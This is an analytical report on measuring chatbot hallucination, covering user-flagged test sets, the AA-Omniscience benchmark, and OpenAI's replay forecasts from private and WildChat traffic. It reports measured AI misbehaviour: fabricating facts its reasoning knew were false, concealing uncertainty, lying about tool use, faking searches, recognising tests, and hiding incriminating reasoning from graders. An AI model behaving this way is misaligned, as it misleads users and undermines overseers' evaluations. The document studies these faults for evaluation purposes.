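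| New model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with search | Prior models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations | 26.8% fewer |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, no search | Prior models | 9.6% fewer hallucinations | 19.7% fewer |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error | None given |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers with an error 3% less common | None given |
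| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 30% lower error rates | Over 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 60% lower error rates | Roughly 60% lower |

All these figures are relative changes. The GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 announcements don't give the underlying rates, so GPT-5.4's 33% reduction could be from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%. The GPT-5.5 card gives relative changes in its text and charts the results. The GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cards chart the absolute rates of incorrect claims and of answers with at least one error.

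Those two cards also include a third set of prompts, which OpenAI describes as representative of "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations. This set is probably the closest of the three to ordinary factual questions, but OpenAI warns that none of the results reflect how common hallucinations are in production.

The GPT-5.5 result is oddly worded. If GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from 81% gives about 100%. That's possible on prompts this hard, but OpenAI may have meant that the claims were 23% less likely to be false. OpenAI attributes the much smaller improvement in whole answers to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If the 23% refers to false claims, GPT-5.5 would have had to make about a quarter more claims per answer to cancel out nearly all of the improvement.

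GPT-5.4's two figures could differ even if its answers were not longer than GPT-5.2's. Suppose every answer has ten claims, and each claim has an independent 15% chance of being wrong. About 80% of answers then contain an error. Cutting the chance to 10% removes a third of the wrong claims, but 65% of answers still contain an error, a reduction of only 19%. The second reduction is smaller because many answers had more than one error, and removing one of them still leaves an answer with an error.

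Reductions reported for successive models can be combined only if the prompts and the grader stayed the same. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant. Together, these would put Sol about 75% below GPT-5.3 Instant. However, in its discussion of safety scores, OpenAI warns that datasets and graders change over time and that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable.

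OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which it lists under alignment. It also says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. Since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, the benchmark probably measures false statements about the model's own capabilities rather than errors about the world. The rates therefore probably don't come from the flagged conversations in Astra's card.

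The figures also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rates had dropped to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, then returned to 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

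### Which errors users report

An error enters the flagged set only if a user notices and reports it. The set therefore misses errors that users believed, some of which may do the most harm.

Suppose ChatGPT gives 10,000 people the wrong opening hours for a shop and another 10,000 the wrong side effects for a medicine. Suppose also that half of the shoppers notice the mistake, but only 5% of the patients do. If 1% of the people who notice a mistake flag it, the test set will contain 50 errors about shops and five about medicines, although the model made both equally often.

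People are also more likely to notice errors about things they already know, such as their own job or hometown, but they may ask a chatbot most often about things they don't know. The flagged set could therefore contain too few of the errors that misled beginners. OpenAI doesn't describe who flags errors or how often.

Users may flag a correct answer because it contradicts something they believe. OpenAI describes these conversations as ones that users flagged as containing errors, but doesn't say whether anyone confirmed the errors. Mistaken flags would add prompts that the older model had answered correctly, making the set easier than it appears.

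The high-stakes set partly makes up for the errors that users miss, because it can include a question about a medicine even if no one noticed a false answer. Results on one set do not reliably predict results on the other. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Luna reduced error rates by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but only about half as much on flagged conversations.

### Why the test favours a newer model

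Suppose 1,000 users each send a model one prompt. The model always fails on 100 of these prompts, fails a quarter of the time on another 400, and never fails on the other 500. The first two groups produce about 100 failures each, so the model's true error rate is 20%.

Suppose users flag all 200 failures and the company uses those prompts as a test. The model will fail again on the 100 prompts it always gets wrong. On each of the other 100, it failed by chance the first time and has a 25% chance of failing again. A rerun therefore produces about 125 failures, a rate of 62.5%, which is more than three times the true error rate.

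Next, the company tests a new model that is also wrong 20% of the time, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's. It fails on about 40 of the 200 prompts. The company could announce a 68% reduction in hallucinations even though the two models are wrong equally often.

Real models from the same company probably share many weaknesses, which makes the bias smaller. The table adds a model that always fails on the same 100 prompts but spreads its other 100 failures evenly across the remaining 900.

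| Model tested on the 200 flagged prompts | True error rate | Measured error rate | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | 20% | 62.5% | None |
| New model with the same hopeless prompts | 20% | 55.6% | 11% |
| New model with unrelated failures | 20% | 20% | 68% |

Rerunning the old model is essential. If the company counted the original answers as failures instead, the old model's error rate would be 100%, and the same model would seem to improve by 37.5% on a second attempt. OpenAI's comparisons use measured rates for the older models, so they seem to avoid this mistake, but they don't remove the advantage a new model gets from having different weaknesses.

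The size of that advantage depends on which model's errors users flagged. If the flagged conversations in the GPT-5.4 test came from GPT-5.2, the comparison was tilted against GPT-5.2. If they came from GPT-4o, the prompts weren't selected for errors by either of the two models being compared, and the comparison was fairer. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models". Reporting the results separately for each model that produced the flagged answers would make the bias much easier to judge.

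OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the GPT-6 Astra card's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra because the prompts had been built to defeat earlier models, and it cautions that those two models' scores don't represent performance on real traffic.

### The case for testing known failures

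Despite this bias, flagged prompts help engineers check whether they have fixed a fault. OpenAI presents its hard prompt sets as "a sensitive research signal over time", and the same invented example shows why. Suppose engineers fix the model's errors on half of the 100 hopeless prompts. The error rate on all 1,000 prompts falls from 20% to 15%. By the same calculation as for HaluEval-Wild, a tester would need about 900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. On the flagged prompts, the rate falls from 62.5% to 37.5%, and the tester would need only about 60 answers from each model.

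The flagged set also makes persistent faults easier to find, because hopeless prompts make up half of it but only a tenth of the original 1,000. Flagging took users some effort, so the errors they flagged probably mattered more to them than a typical error in a random sample.

The biggest limitation is that flags from an old model can't reveal a new model's new faults. The new model with unrelated failures makes about 200 errors on the 1,000 prompts, and engineers who looked only at flagged prompts would miss 160 of them.

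GPT-5.5 may have improved on flagged prompts while getting worse elsewhere. In a separate deception test on representative prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. However, OpenAI suspects that its de-identification process caused false positives and affected the two models differently, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 got worse.

### GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience

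GPT-5.5 looks much worse on a curated benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark measures how well models recall facts in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

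The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't answer correctly. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

In an April 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% of questions answered correctly. CodingFleet, a secondary source that compiled results in May, lists the model's hallucination rate as 86%. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from CodingFleet's figures.

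| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 47% | About 19% | About 34% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions, not 86%. That was still far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered almost as many questions correctly but abstained much more often.

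This definition can make a model look worse when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, for a hallucination rate of 50%. After more training, it correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gives 30 wrong answers, but the denominator falls from 60 questions to 40, so its rate rises to 75%.

The 86% is also compatible with GPT-5.5's improvement on flagged conversations, because OpenAI measured a change from GPT-5.4, while the 86% describes GPT-5.5 alone. A model can improve on its predecessor and still guess too often. GPT-5.5 improved on AA-Omniscience as well, with a net score of 20.1 compared with 5.7 for GPT-5.4 in CodingFleet's table.

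The two tests also measure different abilities. Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience tests whether a model remembers particular facts, while a model answering a ChatGPT user can often omit an uncertain detail or look it up. In OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant test, hallucinations on flagged conversations fell by 22.5% with web access but only 9.6% without it. Better use of search wouldn't improve an AA-Omniscience score, which depends on memory.

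Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hallucination rate of 92%, although OpenAI had reported large improvements for Sol on all three of its prompt sets. The comparison isn't exact, because ChatGPT's version of Sol differs slightly from the one available to developers. GPT-6 Astra's rate was much lower, at 51%, but its accuracy was only modestly higher. This suggests that Astra mainly got better at declining to answer questions it would have got wrong.

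Newer AA-Omniscience scores aren't directly comparable with these. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, and version 1.1, from October, dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most scores fell as a result. Companies could train on the questions that are public, but there is little sign that this has distorted the results. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

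At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini 4 Carbon next at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of questions right. Its net score implies it got about 22% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon had a low hallucination rate but wasn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

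## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's errors

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method estimates a new model's error rates before release by using the model to replay conversations from its predecessor's traffic. Flagged conversations can't provide this estimate, because they don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use and nobody can flag a new model's mistakes until people start using it. Williams and colleagues tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, two of which resemble ordinary factual error, though none matches it exactly. For both, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was less accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

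### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

1. From recent conversations with the old model, pick user messages uniformly at random. Keep the conversation prefix, meaning each message and everything before it, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and calculate the share of answers that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
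5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains pilot forecasts of this kind, which the company used mainly to check for large increases in misbehaviour.

Picking messages uniformly gives long conversations more weight, since a conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly and replayed the final answer in each, so every conversation counted equally. If errors are more common late in long conversations, the two procedures will give different error rates for the same model.

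Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, companies on the Enterprise plan, developers using the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also leaves out every conversation with an attached file, because the software couldn't process them. This is probably the most serious gap for measuring hallucination. When someone uploads a contract and asks what it says about termination, the model may misreport it, but the sample includes such requests only when the user pastes the text instead.

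### What a single message leaves out

Replaying the whole prefix requires more private data than copying out one message, so it matters how much the earlier messages contribute. Tannenbaum found that the last message left out some detail from earlier messages in about half of conversations. Even among conversations with only two user messages, the share was 36.5% for the commercial ones and 26.3% for those from PRISM.

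Choosing a different message wouldn't solve the problem. Among conversations with at least one detail that Tannenbaum's rules could detect, 32.2% of the commercial ones and 24.9% of the PRISM ones had no single message that contained all the detectable details. A tester also couldn't rely on the earlier messages alone, because the last message introduced a new kind of detail in nearly a fifth of conversations.

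Tannenbaum also found that the median last message contained about 36% of the distinct content words the user typed in the whole conversation. An equally long random sample of the user's words would have contained almost as many, so this figure mostly reflects how short single messages are.

To measure how much the missing details affect answers, Tannenbaum suggests giving a model the same last message after the full conversation, after only the user's earlier messages, and on its own. The second version leaves out the old model's answers, which can mislead the new model as well as inform it. If the old model gave the wrong year for a treaty, the new model may repeat a mistake it might never have made itself. Deployment Simulation always includes the old answers. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

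### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with the failure-selected prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards. They used both to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common under a new model. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the failure-selected prompts in 7.

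All 13 cases concern disallowed content, such as hate speech, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination. The gap also depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by failure-selected prompts. In that category, the old and new models both had a failure rate of zero, and the paper counts a tie as a miss. Replay was right in all three cases, but if each replay covered about 200,000 answers, the published rates imply that each correct prediction came from a difference of roughly one flagged answer. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the failure-selected prompts in seven.

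Replay can also forecast the error rate itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 answers, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is expected because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible method would get most of that pattern right. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

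Assuming no change is therefore the harder baseline to beat. Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would do better than GPT-5.2's rates. They scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the real outcome, in which *K* of *N* answers showed the misbehaviour:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

Replay had the better (lower) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). "Fabricated facts", one of the two categories close to hallucination, hurt replay's average most. Without it, replay would have had the better average. Replay's forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and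 the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Replay's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Some difference is expected, because using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, and that assumption is accurate when little changes. Before release, a company doesn't know which categories will change, so it can't choose the better method for each one.

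### Imperfect replay and changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the replay doesn't reproduce the live system or because people start sending different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{replay of new traffic}} \times \frac{\text{replay of new traffic}}{\text{replay of old traffic}}$$

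The first ratio keeps the model and the traffic the same, so apart from chance it reflects only imperfect replay. The second keeps the model and the replay software the same, so it reflects the change in conversations, including the older model's answers in them. The two ratios can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from imperfect replay. With perfect replay, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating answers with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

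Changes in traffic may be harder to deal with. Rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones began nearly six weeks later, on 12 March. Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

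### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

The two categories closest to hallucination are "fabricated facts" and "conceals uncertainty". The first covers cases where a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. For example, it might decide in its reasoning to make up an article title it can't remember, then present that title as real. The second covers cases where a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.

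The table shows rates per 100,000 answers. It includes a third category, "lying about tools", because a model that reports search results it never received also makes an unsupported statement. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
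| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |

The forecast implied that fabricated facts would fall by half from GPT-5.2's rate, but they rose by a fifth. Chance can't explain the miss, because the forecast of 127.2 per 100,000 was based on roughly 250 cases in about 200,000 answers, so its standard error was only about 6%. The forecast also suggested that concealed uncertainty would rise by almost 40%, but it hardly changed. Replay was far better at predicting lies about tools, which more than tripled.

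A clerical error at first hid how badly replay had done on fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues had recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of 127.2 look like an improvement. They found the error after seeing the results and published the correction, although it made their method look worse.

These rates aren't comparable to ordinary factual error rates because the tests count different things. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27% of answers (267.7 per 100,000). In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, according to press reports, 5.8% of its answers had a major error with browsing on. The ratio of these figures, about 1 to 20, doesn't measure the share of errors that were deliberate fabrications.

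"Fabricated facts" excludes honest mistakes. A model that misremembers a bridge as dating from 1932, and reasons from that date, has made a factual error but hasn't fabricated anything. "Conceals uncertainty" can include true statements. If a model isn't sure whether a museum opens on Mondays but tells the user that it does, the grader can flag the answer even if it is correct.

The evidence also differs, because the grader judges these categories by reading the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's factuality grader checks claims online. A model could therefore get a lower rate just by noting less often in its reasoning that a claim is false. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a fall in these categories for recent models wouldn't necessarily mean that they had become more honest.

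False alarms are also a problem at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of good answers would add about 100 cases per 100,000, nearly a third of GPT-5.4's measured rate of fabricated facts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says its grader for this category has lower precision, meaning a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same traffic with the new model and GPT-5.5, then compared the results. The comparison predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty from the new model. This method cancels out distortions that affect both models equally, but not those that affect one model more than the other, which is what OpenAI feared de-identification had done in its GPT-5.5 tests. The company also changed its replay software so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts. Until it keeps the software stable across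 a release, outsiders can't tell whether forecasts in these categories have improved since GPT-5.4.

### How many answers it takes to find a rare error

If a model makes some error in a fraction *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replayed answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. An error that occurs once in 200,000 answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of that size. For a 95% chance, a tester needs about 3/*p* answers, where *p* is the error's rate, which comes to 600,000 in this case. An error that occurs once in ten million answers has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

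A tester has to see an error many times to measure its rate. With *k* cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√*k* of the rate, so reducing it to 10% of the rate takes about 100 cases. Concealed uncertainty occurs in about 250 of every 100,000 answers, so finding 100 cases takes about 40,000 answers. For an error that occurs five times per 100,000, it takes about two million.

Williams and colleagues used a similar calculation when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. An error with an expected count of ten would appear fewer than ten times in nearly half of such samples, so they set the threshold at an expected count of 20, or about one in 35,000 answers. They found nothing new, which is good evidence against common new faults if the search does detect anything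 that appears ten times. The main support for this assumption is that the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

Comparing two models takes even more data. The table shows roughly how many answers are needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Answers needed from each model |
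|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| 250 | 125 | 19,000 |
| 250 | 200 | 140,000 |
| 250 | 225 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 940,000 |

The fourth row is close to the 10% fall in concealed uncertainty that OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the rate was still near GPT-5.4's. OpenAI used a looser 10% significance level, which lowers the number of answers needed to about 470,000. It also tested several categories without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would be expected to look significant by chance.

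The first row is more encouraging for hallucination research. If about 5% of answers contain a major factual error, a few thousand replayed conversations are enough to detect a drop to 4%. Reliably checking thousands of open-ended answers is therefore a bigger obstacle to forecasting ordinary factual errors by replay than sample size is.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may not behave as it does with users. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. If a model checks its facts more carefully during a test, its measured hallucination rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so a model that recognises an exam question might guess where it would have told a user that it didn't know.

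Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it was real use or a test. They also had monitors search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model.

| | Real chats | Replayed chats | Conventional tests |
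|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real chats it mistook for tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and such chats do resemble tests.

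The detector's success doesn't prove that the tested model behaved differently. The detector identified every example from SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems, as a test, yet GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on those problems. None of the conventional tests in the comparison was a hallucination benchmark. SimpleQA's short factual questions probably look just as artificial as exam problems, but how much that changes a model's error rate is unknown.

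The similar percentages for real and replayed chats show that replay adds few obvious clues, but not that the two are indistinguishable, because the detector judged each conversation separately. Williams and colleagues ran a harder test on coding work by OpenAI staff, in which a detector saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. A language model simulated the results of each command. At first, the detector mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

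That kind of realism is less useful for checking facts. If a simulator generates a convincing but fake web page, a model's summary can match the page and still be false. A replay that measures hallucination needs the real pages, preferably as they were when the user asked.

Newer models may also notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that these mentions made its tests of Astra less informative. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than purpose-built ones, but the 5.12% figure applies only to GPT-5.2, so testers would need to remeasure it for each new model.

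## Can public logs stand in for private traffic?

Deployment Simulation needs recent conversations that only the company running the chatbot can see. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of whether outsiders could instead replay public WildChat conversations, using ones from 2023 and 2024. The rates measured on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat rates are accurate enough to tell common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, but usually too rough to show that a new model is slightly better than an old one.

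### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to regenerate the last answer in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. They then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the new answers with the rate in each model's ChatGPT traffic after release.

A companion blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5. It covers 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and eight of misalignment, such as lying about tools. The production rates came from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. Some of the blog post's figures differ from the paper's because of the extra models.

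OpenAI had advantages an outsider wouldn't have. It generated the WildChat answers with ChatGPT's full set of safety systems and applied the same grader to both sets of conversations. In the main analysis, the grader could also read the model's reasoning. Outsiders normally use a model through an API and can't see its raw reasoning, so their estimates would probably be less accurate.

### How close the estimates were

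| Measure | Paper, three models | Blog post, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, WildChat | Factor of 2.44 | Not given |
| Average error, recent ChatGPT data | Factor of 1.75 | Not given |
| Better of two models identified | 63.9% of the time | Not given |
| Range containing 95% of estimates | Not given | Within a factor of about 11 |
| Correlation with production rates | Positive | 0.65 |
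| Average error on misalignment, reasoning visible | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
| Average error on misalignment, reasoning hidden | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.0 |

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18.

Individual estimates can be much worse than the average. Only 95% of estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, so a rate of 50 per 100,000 measured on WildChat could correspond to a production rate anywhere from about 5 to 550 per 100,000. Accuracy also varied by model. Adding o3 and GPT-5 raised the average error on misalignment from 2.5 to 3.6, which implies an average of roughly 5 to 6 for those two models.

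Sheahan and Carroll report a moderate correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat and production rates. As with the private forecasts, much of this correlation could come from some categories being far more common than others under every model. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, which removes that effect, and the rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 categories. Swapping first and third place in an otherwise correct ranking of five models gives 0.6, so the WildChat rankings were informative but often wrong.

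The paper's figure of 63.9% leads to the same conclusion. Comparisons using WildChat prompts misidentified the better of two models more than a third of the time, and guessing would do so half the time. Replaying private traffic gave the right direction in 20 of 27 comparisons between successive models (74%), although these covered only disallowed content.

For some purposes, an outsider may not need to replay anything. Williams and colleagues published production rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would keep GPT-5.2's rates gives a geometric mean error of about 1.8 across their 20 categories. The same calculation gives 1.75 for the private forecasts, so the paper's averages are probably geometric means too. An outsider who knew an older model's rates would therefore probably make more accurate forecasts, on average, by reusing them than by replaying WildChat. WildChat is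 more useful when a company has published no production rates, or when the outsider is looking for a fault that the older model didn't have.

### Fabrication, hidden doubt and false reports about tools

None of the categories directly measures hallucination, but three are related to it. Sheahan and Carroll class all three among six "agentic" categories, those most relevant to multi-step tasks in which a model uses tools. They report that errors were about 37 times as large in these six categories as in the other 13.

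A typical estimate can't have been that far off. Six categories and five models give 30 estimates, and the smallest possible error is a factor of 1, so the 30 must have had an average error of at least 37. But only about five of the 95 estimates missed by more than a factor of 11. If the average is an arithmetic mean, those five must have missed by an average factor of more than 160. The 37 therefore probably reflects a few very large misses, perhaps where WildChat produced no cases of a fault that was common in ChatGPT.

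The **fabricated facts** category covers claims that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue. Even recent private conversations gave a forecast for GPT-5.4 that was off by a factor of 2.5, so WildChat's age can't be the only source of error. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't apply the definition properly, because it can spot a made-up book title but can't tell whether the model knew the title was made up.

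Hiding the reasoning about tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, the largest increase of any category. Suppose a model finds two different deadlines for a grant and gives the user one of them as definite, expressing doubt only in its reasoning. An outsider who looked up the deadline could tell whether the answer was false, but not whether the model had hidden its doubt.

Across all eight misalignment categories, hiding the reasoning raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0. A threefold increase in one category would raise a geometric mean of 3.6 to about 4.1, so concealed uncertainty alone could account for the whole change. In the paper's smaller set of models, the increase from 2.5 to 3.1 wasn't statistically significant. Outsiders can probably manage without the reasoning for many categories, but not for concealed uncertainty.

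The grader has better evidence for lies about tools, because it could still see the tool calls when the reasoning was hidden. An outsider who runs the tools can also compare what a search returned with what the model told the user. But people wrote their WildChat messages to chatbots without today's tools, so few of the messages are likely to call for long searches or work on files.

WildChat can still reveal some new faults in tool use. Replaying its conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to ChatGPT's. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, more than a year after the last of these conversations, so prompts from a log can trigger faults that the log doesn't contain.

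### Why the rates differ

Sheahan and Carroll suggest several reasons why WildChat falls short, including its age, its short conversations and its lack of agentic tasks. They didn't test these separately, but other research gives some idea of how much they matter.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found that English prompts changed even within WildChat's first 13 months. They used MAUVE, which measures how similar collections of text are, with lower scores meaning greater differences. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05. Where users live may therefore matter more than a gap of a few months, but the gap between WildChat and the ChatGPT traffic is longer than any they could study.

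They also trained small models on older prompts and compared them with models whose training included newer ones. In one example, the model trained on older prompts lost 53% of comparisons on later prompts and won about 30%. Changes in prompts over time can therefore affect performance, but OpenAI's large models learned from far more varied data and may be less sensitive to them.

Public logs differ from private traffic in more than age, so a newer version of WildChat wouldn't necessarily be closer to the traffic of a mainstream chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson found that complex research questions rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Bing Copilot tasks over six months in 2024. In WildChat, they fell from 22.7% to 11.3% between spring 2023 and August 2024.

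About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had two user messages or fewer, so most replays tested a model's first or second answer. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* and found an average of 6.0 turns per conversation. All 300 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so they were heavier users than most. WildChat users who met the same conditions averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how people used the two services.

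Differences in sampling widen the mismatch between public logs and private traffic. OpenAI's private replay picked user messages at random, which favours long conversations, while the WildChat replay used only the last answer in each conversation. A tester could reduce the mismatch by giving long WildChat conversations more weight, although there might be too few of them to reveal rare faults.

Bare greetings made up 3% of the sample, too few to explain an error of 2.44. If a model never erred in reply to greetings and erred on 5% of everything else, the greetings would lower its overall rate only to 4.85%. Repeated automated prompts could have a larger effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests models' explanations of their behaviour, limits this effect by keeping at most five WildChat prompts with the same first 100 characters.

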